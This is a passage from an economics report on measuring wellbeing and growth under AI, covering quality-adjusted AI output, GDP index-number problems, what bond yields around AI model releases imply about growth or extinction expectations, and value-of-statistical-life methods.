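Symbols with a zero refer to the United States, c is average consumption, and σ is the standard deviation of log consumption, a measure of inequality. The first term is the percentage difference in life expectancy, multiplied by what a year of life is worth in the country. The other terms are the differences in consumption, leisure and inequality. Inequality lowers the score because the poor lose more wellbeing from having less than the rich gain from having more.

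In 2005, life expectancy was 80.1 years in France and 77.4 in the United States, a difference of 3.5%. Jones and Klenow set ū at 5, on a scale where average US consumption is 1, so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. A year of life in France is valued at about 4.3 after adjusting for the lower consumption there and, by smaller amounts, for work and inequality. Longer lives add 0.035 × 4.3, or about 0.15, to log λ.

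For their main results Jones and Klenow use household surveys and death rates at each age, which give slightly different numbers from the simple formula. They start from GDP per person and apply each correction in turn:

| Correction for France | Change in log λ | Level after the correction (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | – | 67.2 |
| Consumption is a smaller share of GDP | −0.152 | 57.7 |
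| People live longer | +0.155 | 67.4 |
| People work less | +0.083 | 73.2 |
| Consumption is more equal | +0.102 | 81.1 |
| Working hours are more equal | +0.124 | 91.8 |

So France goes from about two thirds of the US level to more than nine tenths. The average American, counting children and pensioners, worked 877 hours a year, and the average French person 535. Working hours were also spread more evenly in France, which matters because in the model each extra hour of work is more unpleasant than the last.

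Across the 13 countries in the main comparison, the correlation between this measure and GDP per person is 0.98. The correlation is this high despite large gaps for individual countries because incomes in the sample differ by a factor of more than 64. The median gap between the two measures is about 35%. *Growth and well-being*, Jones and Klenow's summary of their work in Microeconomic Insights, gives the example of Singapore, where income was 117% of the US level but welfare was only 57%. Welfare was lower because people worked long hours and the country invested so much that it consumed less than half of its GDP.

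The measure also gives different growth rates. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare grew 3.1% a year on average, while income grew 2.1%. Rising life expectancy added more than a percentage point a year in most of the world, though not in sub-Saharan Africa. In Botswana, income grew 6.3% a year, one of the fastest rates in the world, but welfare grew only 2.9%. AIDS cut life expectancy from 60.5 years to 52.1, which reduced welfare growth by 1.1 percentage points a year. Rising investment and longer working hours, which came at the expense of consumption and leisure, reduced it by more than another point. A new technology that saved many lives cheaply would hardly affect GDP, but it would raise this measure as soon as death rates fell.

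Jones and Klenow acknowledge that their measure leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. It also treats every fall in working hours as a gain in leisure, whether people chose to work less or lost their jobs. If AI put many people out of work, the measure would subtract their lost consumption but count all their lost working hours as a benefit.

### Adjusting AI for quality

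The repairs so far start from what people get out of goods. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, start from production and estimate how much AI the United States makes. They take the electricity that AI data centres use, work out how many hours of chip time it can power, and value those hours at the price of renting the chips. By this method, spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing by more than 140% in both 2024 and 2025.

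A dollar of computing also produces much more AI than it did a year earlier. To account for this, Korinek and McKelvey build two deflators, which are price indexes that convert spending into quantity. One is for inference (running finished models) and the other is for training new models.

For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use prices at fixed performance. OpenRouter, an online marketplace, lists what companies charge for each model per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Korinek and McKelvey sort models into levels of ability, find the cheapest model at each level, and track that lowest price from month to month. A new, higher level enters the index only in the month after it first appears, so its arrival doesn't count as a price change. The price per token falls about 97% a year, so a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as a year earlier. But models'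 answers also get longer, by a factor of about 2.2 a year. After correcting for this, they find the price falls 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much.

Training has no comparable market price, so they use the pace of algorithmic progress instead. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model to the same performance by about two thirds each year, so one unit of computing can achieve what took nearly three units a year earlier.

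For 2025 the calculation goes as follows:

- Spending on inference rose 2.4-fold and each dollar bought about 16 times as much, so the quantity of inference rose about 39-fold.
- The amount of computing for training rose 3.1-fold, since chips became both more numerous and more powerful. Better algorithms nearly tripled its effect, so the quantity of training rose about 9-fold.
- Korinek and McKelvey assume that each use gets half of the computing. The average of the two increases is about 24-fold, which is growth of 2,271%.

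A 142% increase in spending thus becomes an increase of more than 2,000% in quality-adjusted output. That figure also depends on the formula used in the last step, a simple average of the two increases weighted by the earlier year's spending. Fisher's formula would give about 1,750%.

The largest uncertainty is whether models that score equally well on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are equally valuable to users. Korinek and McKelvey say they don't know. They also note that people use powerful models for simple tasks, where the extra ability is wasted. National statisticians are much more cautious, and treat even a 20–30% annual fall in quality-adjusted prices as unusual. But even if the true fall in price were much smaller than 94%, AI output would be growing far faster than almost anything else in the accounts.

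Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", treating the industry as a separate economy that imports electricity and labour and sells its output to everyone else. This GDP was about $251 billion in 2025 at current prices, but $31 trillion at 2023 prices, roughly as much as the whole US economy. Because nobody would have bought anything like that much AI at 2023 prices, the larger figure doesn't mean that AI matters as much as everything else Americans make.

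### How one year can have four growth rates

When a good changes this quickly, measured growth in the whole economy depends on how statisticians calculate it. Suppose an economy has an output of $100, of which AI is $1. Over a year, the quantity of AI rises by 2,000%, or 21-fold, while spending on it rises to $2.40 and everything else stays the same.

| Method | Output in first year | Output in second year | Growth |
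|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $100 | $99 + $21 = $120 | 20% |
| New prices | $99 + $0.11 = $99.11 | $99 + $2.40 = $101.40 | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean (Fisher's formula) | – | – | 10.8% |

(At new prices, the first year's AI is worth only $2.40 / 21, or $0.11.)

The statisticians calculated every one of these rows correctly. For computers and oranges, old prices gave 5.0% and new prices gave 4.8%, so the choice hardly mattered. Here the two answers differ by a factor of almost nine, even though AI is only 1% of output at the start. The mean of the two is a compromise, and there is no special reason to think it is the true figure.

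How often statisticians update the weights also matters. If AI grows at a steady rate through the year and they apply Fisher's formula every quarter, growth comes to only about 5%, because they no longer value the whole year's increase partly at the high price from the start of the year. If the AI industry became a large part of the economy while its prices were still collapsing, the choice of how to link the periods could change the growth rate by more than a normal year's growth.

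### Why most of this does not reach GDP

Much of AI's output never enters GDP directly, because GDP counts only final goods to avoid counting the same work twice. When an architect pays for AI to help design a house, the AI is an intermediate input, and only the finished house counts. If the AI becomes 16 times better, GDP rises only if the architect designs more or better houses and statisticians notice the difference. Household subscriptions do count, as do exports and investment in data centres. Training could count too, since the national accounts already treat research and development as investment.

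Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper limit on what the official figures could be missing. If all the improvement in AI had passed straight into final goods, US real GDP growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They don't believe this happened, and say that errors in measuring AI are not yet large enough to change the headline figures much. Earlier research on computers and the internet similarly found that the errors were real but too small to explain why productivity growth had slowed.

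They expect AI to be different eventually. Better chips and free websites could add only so much to the economy because people had limited time to use them. AI may instead replace human labour. Firms would then compare the price of AI with wages rather than with the price of last year's AI, and the price might stop falling so quickly. Growth that had barely shown up in GDP could then appear there quite suddenly. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will use AI, and no one can confirm it in advance from production figures.

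### What statistical offices cannot yet see

Statistical offices also lack basic information about who uses AI and for what. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, but only about 15.5 million paid for its standard service. Official surveys usually group firms' AI purchases with other software. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but surveys like these typically don't record how much firms use it or what they spend on it. Many firms also get AI as part of other products, such as search engines or office software.

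A complete record of purchases would still miss changes in how people work. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the Industrial Revolution. If statisticians had recorded trade between industries then, their tables would have shown mills buying more steam engines and selling more cotton. They would have had to count the factories and the textile workers in towns to see that work was moving into factories. Similarly, a newspaper might use AI to write routine articles and keep a few editors to check them. The official figures would show fewer journalists, but not that the remaining ones do a different job.

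Services are a particular problem. Statisticians often measure the output of health care by what it costs or earns, so if AI helps a hospital make more accurate diagnoses for less money, measured output can fall even though patients do better. Coyle and Poquiz expect more cases like this, at least in the short run, as AI removes paperwork and other transactions that used to count towards GDP. This would be the output-saving change that Hulten and Nakamura describe, on a larger scale.

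TFP should reflect some of these improvements, but it is a residual, so it would show them late and would not reveal their cause. Coyle and Poquiz would rather measure time directly, both how long firms take to make things and how long people spend on each task at work and at home. Much past progress consisted of doing things faster, as when steamships replaced sailing ships. Time-use surveys already exist, but they are infrequent and not detailed enough, and statisticians rarely connect them to production figures. Technology companies hold much better data, but statistical offices could use it only if the companies agreed to share it.

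### What the repairs cannot fix

Trammell points out that even if statistical offices solved all these problems, the repaired measures, like GDP itself, would work properly only if everyone had the same homothetic tastes.

The economy of food and string quartets shows why GDP-B doesn't help. GDP-B adds the value people get from a new good when it first appears, which ordinary statistics miss. In that model the number of performances grows from zero, so there is no missing value to add at the start. GDP-B growth therefore falls towards 1%, just as GDP growth does. Expanded GDP has the same weakness, because it multiplies ordinary GDP by 1 + θ. Choosing θ to cancel the error would require already knowing people's true wellbeing.

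Jones and Klenow's measure avoids part of the problem. Life expectancy and working hours don't depend on a price index, so the measure would still register a technology that lengthened lives or shortened the working week. But its consumption term comes from ordinary real consumption, and if that misstates the value of new goods, the measure does too. Jones and Klenow also judge every country by a single set of preferences, which is the first limitation they list.

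The repairs are most useful when people are choosing from roughly the same goods. France and the United States had access to the same technology in 2005, so it makes sense to ask which had the better combination of income, leisure and health. Consumer surplus surveys can show whether a free product matters more than its revenue suggests, and repeating them every few months can show whether people value it more over time. Korinek and McKelvey's figures describe the capacity of one industry and can be useful even though they don't measure wellbeing. For example, a finance ministry that relies on taxing wages could use them to judge how soon AI might be able to replace a large share of workers, even while GDP growth looks normal.

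## What do interest rates say about the change people expect?

GDP, even in its repaired versions, measures output already produced. Interest rates depend partly on what people expect, so they might reveal a coming change years before it appears in GDP. Someone who lends to the US government for 30 years has to consider how rich they will be when they get the money back, and whether they will be alive to spend it. The relevant figure is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation.

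### The Euler equation

Suppose a person can either spend a dollar today or lend it at a real rate r and spend 1 + r dollars next year. If lending would bring more wellbeing, they lend more, which leaves less to spend now and makes each remaining dollar more valuable. They stop when the two options are equally good:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × u′(C₁)

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, and u′(C) is the benefit of an extra dollar when consumption is C. People discount next year's benefit because they are impatient (ρ) and because they might not live to enjoy it (δ). For the economy as a whole, δ is the yearly chance of human extinction. Economists call this condition the Euler equation.

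To get a simpler version, assume that the benefit of an extra dollar falls by γ% whenever consumption rises by 1%. The number γ is called curvature. If γ is 1, someone with twice the consumption gets half as much from an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, they get a quarter as much. When consumption grows at a rate g, an extra dollar next year brings e^(−γg) times the benefit of an extra dollar now. Put that into the condition and take logarithms, and for small rates

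r = ρ + γg + δ

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus curvature (how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer) times expected consumption growth, plus the yearly chance of extinction. It rises with expected growth because people who expect to be richer want to borrow and spend some of that money now. Every loan needs a lender, so the rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

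With impatience at 1%, the equation gives these rates:

| What people expect | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% | 5% |
| 5% growth | 6% | 11% |
| 2% growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction | 5% | 7% |
| 30% growth | 31% | 61% |

A rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% adds 3 percentage points to the interest rate if γ is 1 and 6 points if γ is 2. Economists usually put γ between about 0.5 and 5, so the same change in beliefs could add from 1.5 to 15 points. A 2% yearly chance of extinction adds 2 points whatever the value of γ. Over 30 years, that yearly risk adds up to a 45% chance of extinction.

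### Why both good and catastrophic AI should raise rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to ask whether financial markets expected transformative AI. If people expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will hardly matter to them later. Savings would also be useless if AI kills everyone. Either expectation would lead people to save less today, which would raise long-term real rates. The increase should be easy to detect, because 30% growth implies a rate of 31% in the baseline case, and no real rate in their data had exceeded 5%.

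They argued that share prices are a worse guide than interest rates. A chipmaker's high share price could reflect hope of beneficial AI but not fear of extinction. Even when investors expect beneficial AI, the effect on share prices is ambiguous, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

Long-term real rates were low at the time. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% during 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it until it is repaid. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They thought it reasonable to trust the markets, but pointed out that anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply or bet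 that rates would rise.

How much low rates rule out depends on the length of the bond. A bond is worthless to its owner after extinction, and also after the arrival of such abundance that money no longer matters. If people put a probability p on either event happening before the bond matures in n years, the yield rises by −ln(1 − p) / n:

| Chance of extinction or abundance before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
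|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The yields of 2022 were therefore strong evidence that investors did not think such an event was likely within ten years. They were much weaker evidence about whether investors saw a 10% chance of one over 30 years, because that belief would raise yields by less than they often move in a few months.

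Uncertainty about growth lowers the real interest rate. An extra dollar is worth most to people if things go badly, so they save more when the future is harder to predict, which economists call precautionary saving. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of their essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish show that this lowers the real rate by ½γ²V, where V is the variance of growth. Suppose γ is 2 and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 3%, which on its own would add 2 points to the rate. If the standard deviation of growth also rises from 2% to 10%, precautionary saving subtracts 1.9 points, and the rate barely moves. For the same reason, the risk of a disaster that would leave survivors poor could lower rates, even though the risk of extinction would raise them.

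### Do rates follow growth in practice?

Earlier research often found only a weak relationship between real rates and growth, and sometimes a negative one. Chow and colleagues blame much of this on poor measurement. Most bonds repay a fixed sum of money, so researchers had to estimate the real rate by subtracting expected inflation, which they usually guessed from past inflation. Inflation-linked bonds avoid the problem because their payments rise with prices.

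Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher ten-year real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten years. Taken literally, the line fitted to their data predicts growth of 2.6% a year for the United States, where the real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% a year for Britain, where it was −0.2%.

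The 2023 paper adds surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, covering inflation and growth over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues used the inflation forecasts to calculate real rates, subtracted an allowance for the risk of government default, and compared the results with expected growth. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and they rose when forecasters raised their expectations. Chow and colleagues also used changes in expected growth that came from new patents to check that growth expectations move rates and not the other way round.

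This is good evidence that ordinary differences in expected growth affect real rates. But the ten-year periods overlap and the countries' economies tend to move together, so there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be in the charts. Expected growth was also nowhere near 30% in any of these countries.

There is no comparable evidence for extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on how individuals respond to news about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they can't show whether bond investors would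 recognise a shared risk of extinction or act on it.

### Real yields in 2026

Long-term real yields have risen sharply since the original essay. The US 30-year real yield rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.91% in July 2026, according to Richter's *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (2026). By mid-August it was around 3%, close to an 18-year high, Reuters reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026).

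The ten-year US real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). At an auction on 19 November, investors received 2.903%, the highest real yield at any US auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds since July 2002, according to the German report *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026).

A rate of 2.91% on Chow and colleagues' line corresponds to growth of about 4% a year over the next decade, which would be fast for the United States but far from explosive. If the whole rise of 1.3 points since the end of 2022 came instead from a greater chance of extinction or abundance, it would correspond to a chance of about 12% within ten years.

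Both calculations attribute the entire rise to AI, but there are other explanations. The ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.83 points between late February, just before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the end of the summer. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) attributes 0.76 points of that to the real yield, so investors were not mainly worried about inflation. Mint's explanation is the amount of borrowing, since investors want a higher yield before they will buy so many bonds. The US budget deficit is about 6% of GDP, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August, according to Reuters, more than double their total for all of 2025.

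Yields also jump for reasons unrelated to the distant future. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026) links that month's rise in ordinary yields to unexpectedly high inflation in October, which made investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise its rate further.

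Some investors think bond yields reflect expectations of faster growth. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that the rise in yields may partly be due to an expected AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reported that by one measure stronger growth expectations were the main cause of the rise. Halperin was more cautious, and discussed on a March podcast why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth were not yet showing up in interest rates (summarised in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

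AI can raise interest rates without anyone expecting it to transform their life. Companies that borrow to build data centres push up yields now, even if their lenders expect to be no richer in 2040 than they would have been without AI.

### Yields around the release of new models

Too many things affect the level of yields to isolate the effect of AI, so economists have looked at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, last revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major new model.

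Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds fell around the release of new AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors thought that better AI meant faster growth. The falls seem to have started two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers often had early access.

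The pattern could be due to chance, since there were only 30 dates and bond prices react to many other things. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result as extreme as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of different bonds they examined. For 30 days on either side, it would occur about 13% of the time, so the result for that period is not strong evidence.

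The pattern is clearer when the releases are split by how forecasts of AI's arrival changed around them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users when the first general AI will arrive. Their median date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell mostly around the first group, and those falls are unlikely to be due to chance, even over the longer window. Yields changed much less around the other 13, and those changes could easily be due to chance.

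Yields fell on good news but, oddly, did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were also good news, but less so. Metaculus also asks whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, and the average forecast rose by 1.3 points around the good releases and by 0.5 points even around the bad ones.

The result holds up fairly well. Leaving out any single release changes it little, as does controlling for economic surprises and the tone of the news. After removing two or three particular releases, the falls remain but could be due to chance. More than half of the dates are in 2025, when releases came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

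### How a fall in yields becomes 0.049 points of growth

To interpret the falls, Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the Euler equation in which a single average person stands for everyone. The calculation has four steps:

- They look at forward rates, which are the rates for lending that starts in the future. If a 10-year bond yields 2% and a 20-year bond yields 2.5%, someone who buys the longer one is in effect lending from year 10 to year 20 at 3%. Starting ten years ahead allows time for AI to affect growth.
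- They subtract the average change in these rates over all dates from the average change around releases. This leaves a fall of 0.098 points per release.
- They check whether uncertainty could be the cause. In their model, uncertainty about AI's effect on growth builds up over time, so a change in it would affect distant years more than near ones. They found almost no such difference, which leaves expected growth and the chance of extinction or abundance.
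- They apply the Euler equation. If the chance of extinction or abundance did not change and γ is 2, expected growth must have fallen by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 points. If growth expectations did not change, the yearly chance of extinction or abundance must have fallen by 0.098 points.

The figure of 0.049 depends on the assumed curvature, γ. If γ were 1, the same fall in rates would imply that expected growth fell by 0.098 points.

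Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large. They are implausible under either interpretation. Under the first, expected annual growth fell by a total of 1.47 points over 30 releases, which would wipe out most of the growth that people in rich countries are used to. Under the second, the yearly chance of extinction or abundance fell by 2.9 points. Since that chance can't go below zero, investors would have had to start from at least 2.9% a year, or nearly 60% over 30 years.

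Extinction and abundance cannot be the whole explanation, because long-dated ordinary bonds rose more in price around releases than inflation-linked ones did. Either event would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move their prices in the same proportion.

An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's blog post about that version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi now lean toward "yes". Government bonds have no direct connection to AI, so if their prices move when a new model appears, investors must think that AI could affect the whole economy. That conclusion is reasonable if the pattern is real, but it doesn't show which effect investors have in mind.

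### Does AI news explain the rise in the natural rate?

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) investigate why interest rates have risen since 2020. They use four models of bond prices to estimate, day by day, the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. This is their measure of the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded. All four estimates rose by about a percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021, and most of the rise came by the end of 2023.

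Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in the estimates over the three days around each of 26 AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points on those days, so AI releases don't explain the rise. Changes in similar windows around 52 pieces of news about taxes, spending and the deficit account for about a fifth of it. Changes around Federal Reserve meetings account for none of the rise, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

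Their list of AI dates comes from Andrews and Farboodi, with one date corrected, so the two papers are not independent evidence that yields fall when a model comes out. A three-day window also misses anything investors learn gradually, for example by using a model for several months or watching how much companies spend on it. The data end in September 2025, before yields rose in 2026.

Yields can fall on bad AI news as well as good, as they did in one week of autumn 2026, though one week proves little. Investors were worried about slowing revenue growth at Anthropic and the falling price of debt issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology shares fell 5.5%, and the ten-year yield fell by about 0.17 points, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). Investors often buy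 government bonds when shares fall, which lowers yields, and many had been betting against bonds and had to buy them back.

Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise the natural rate because firms will invest more and households will save less. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would let the Federal Reserve keep rates lower.

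### Who gets the gains?

The simple Euler equation treats everyone as one person, but the people who gain from AI may not be the people who buy government bonds. Several economists think this could explain why yields fall on good news.

In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, good AI news raises share prices and makes wealthy households richer. These households save a larger share of what they have, so saving rises. Some of the extra saving goes into bonds, which pushes yields down. This could happen even if nearly everyone expected to be better off.

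Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a bleaker version by Caleb Maresca. If AI replaces most human labour, wage earners may end up poorer while those who own shares in AI companies become much richer. Wage earners who expect this want safe savings, so they accept a very low return on bonds. In Maresca's main case, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

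Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2023. They argued that investors influence asset prices in proportion to their wealth, so if a newly rich minority wanted to spend more now, rates would still rise. They also thought that economy-wide growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting most people. The argument about wealth is weaker if the rich mostly hold shares and leave safe bonds to others, as in Maresca's model.

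An earlier model by the same economist gives the opposite result. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that when transformative AI arrives, each household will control a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and accept low earnings from capital because owning it will give them a larger share of the AI labour. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. AI takes over most human work in both of Maresca's models, but rates go to nearly zero in one and above 10% in the other because different people end up owning the gains.

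Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of AI models whose weights companies keep private, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely. This reading is tentative, and the two groups of models may differ in other ways.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron have an explanation that doesn't depend on who gains. If AI speeds up growth, tax revenue rises and the US government is less likely to have trouble repaying its debts. Its bonds become safer, so investors accept a lower yield. The price of insurance against a US default should then fall on good AI news, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern. They also expected the gap between corporate and government yields to widen as government debt became relatively safer, but it did not. This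 counts against the explanation, though AI news also affects how risky companies are, which could hide a change in the safety of government debt.

### Growth through new goods

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog that the economist Tyler Cowen co-writes, objects that this depends on the kind of growth. Having more of the goods that already exist gives people less reason to want another dollar, but new goods give them new reasons to want one. For example, someone who expects a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a strong reason to save, however rich they expect to be.

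In Trammell's 2025 example of an automated economy, real GDP grows 30% a year while the real interest rate is only 1%. Extra units of the new good never become less valuable, so the growth term in the Euler equation is zero and the real rate equals the 1% rate of impatience. If nobody had invented the new good, the same growth would have come entirely from the old one, whose extra units lose value as fast as its quantity rises, and the real rate would have been 31%.

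In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues accept that new goods might keep the value of an extra dollar high. In that case, the prospect of beneficial AI would leave interest rates unchanged, although the prospect of extinction would still raise them. Real tastes probably lie somewhere between the two cases. But the objection is most serious for transformative technologies, which forecasters most want to use interest rates to predict, because these will probably bring many new goods.

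### Different beliefs, same interest rate

With impatience at 1% and curvature at 1, each of these sets of beliefs gives a real rate of 3%, close to the actual yield in 2026:

| What people expect | Effect of growth | Effect of uncertainty | Effect of extinction risk | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% | +2 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Growth of 1% and a 1% yearly chance of extinction | +1 | 0 | +1 | 3% |
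| Average growth of 4%, with a standard deviation of 20% | +4 | −2 | 0 | 3% |
| Growth of 30%, all through new goods that keep extra spending valuable, and a 2% yearly chance of extinction | 0 | 0 | +2 | 3% |

The table leaves out ownership, which could move any of these rates up or down. A real interest rate therefore reflects a mix of beliefs about growth, risk and who will own the gains, so it can't show on its own how fast technology is advancing. Other prices can rule out some possibilities, as the comparison of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds did for extinction. But even a perfectly understood interest rate would measure only how quickly people expect the value of an extra dollar to fall. To estimate how well off people expect to be, economists also need to know how much those people value staying alive.

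## Can people's willingness to pay for safety show how well off they are?

People show how much they value staying alive when they pay extra for a safer car or demand higher wages for a dangerous job. Trammell and Jones combine such choices with interest rates to estimate how fast wellbeing is growing, without using real GDP. In their main estimate, Americans' wellbeing over the rest of their lives has risen about sevenfold since 1940, whereas conventional methods suggest it has roughly doubled. Their approach avoids the worst problems of GDP, but small changes in the data produce very different estimates.

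### Extra pay for dangerous work

Suppose a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and people will take it only for an extra $1,000 a year. Among 10,000 such workers, about one extra person dies each year, and the workers together receive $10 million for the risk. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the payment for a small risk divided by the size of the risk, here $1,000 / (1/10,000).

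The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) is often misunderstood. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) stresses that the VSL puts a value on small reductions in risk, not on life itself. Someone with a VSL of $10 million would not agree to die for $10 million. The Department uses the figure to judge whether safety measures are worth their cost. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts counted only the victim's lost earnings, and most people thought the resulting value was too low.

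Most estimates of the VSL come from comparing wages. In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn (2003) matched men's wages from five American censuses to the death rate in each man's industry. They estimated how much more men earned in deadlier industries, after allowing for differences such as age, education, race and state. Among men aged 18 to 30 with some or all of a high school education, each extra death per million hours of work was associated with an extra $5.35 an hour in 1980 (in 1990 dollars). Over a million hours, that comes to $5.35 million for one extra death, which is the VSL. The same calculation for 1940 gives just under $1 million.

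The extra pay workers received for each unit of risk rose more than fivefold over those forty years, even though work became much safer. If workers had cared less about further improvements once their jobs were fairly safe, that extra pay would have fallen, so the demand for safety must have grown.

### From the VSL to lifetime utility

A worker who considers a small extra risk of death, ε, could lose all the wellbeing they expect from the rest of their life. This is their lifetime utility, W, measured from a zero at death. The risk therefore costs them ε × W. In return they get m dollars, which bring a benefit of m × u′, where u′ is the benefit of one extra dollar. They are only just willing to take the job when the two are equal:

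m × u′ = ε × W

The VSL is m / ε, so

VSL = W / u′

The VSL can therefore rise because life has become better or because an extra dollar matters less. To separate the two, rearrange the equation to get W = VSL × u′. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts:

growth in W = growth in VSL + growth in u′

Nobody can observe u′ directly, but by the Euler equation it grows at the rate of impatience, ρ, minus the interest rate, i. This gives Trammell and Jones's main result:

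growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + ρ − i

People might also save less because they could die before they spend the money. Trammell and Jones remove this complication by assuming that everyone can buy fair annuities, which divide the savings of people who die among those who survive. The extra return to survivors exactly makes up for the risk of dying, so ordinary mortality drops out of the formula.

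The formula doesn't need a price index, so nobody has to estimate how much better this year's phone is than last year's or decide how much weight to give each type of good. If every price and wage doubles, the VSL in dollars doubles and the benefit of an extra dollar halves, so W stays the same. Similarly, if inflation is 3 points higher and lenders expect it, VSL growth and the interest rate both rise by 3 points and the effects cancel.

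The value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects new goods, better health and greater freedom, because people weighing a risk of dying consider everything they would lose. A conventional calculation assigns a fixed level of wellbeing to each level of real consumption, so it would rank Nathan Rothschild, who died in 1836 with a vast fortune but no antibiotics, far above almost everyone alive now. Under the VSL approach, the same real consumption can bring more wellbeing in 2024 than in 1836.

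Trammell explains in *Utility Growth and the VSL* why other kinds of behaviour can't fill this gap. Suppose that in one world a year's wellbeing is ln c, where c is consumption. In another it is ln c plus one point for every decade that passes, because life keeps getting better in ways that don't depend on spending. An extra dollar adds the same amount of wellbeing in both worlds, so people save and invest identically and differ only in their choices about staying alive, even though wellbeing grows much faster in the second world.

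### The United States since 1940

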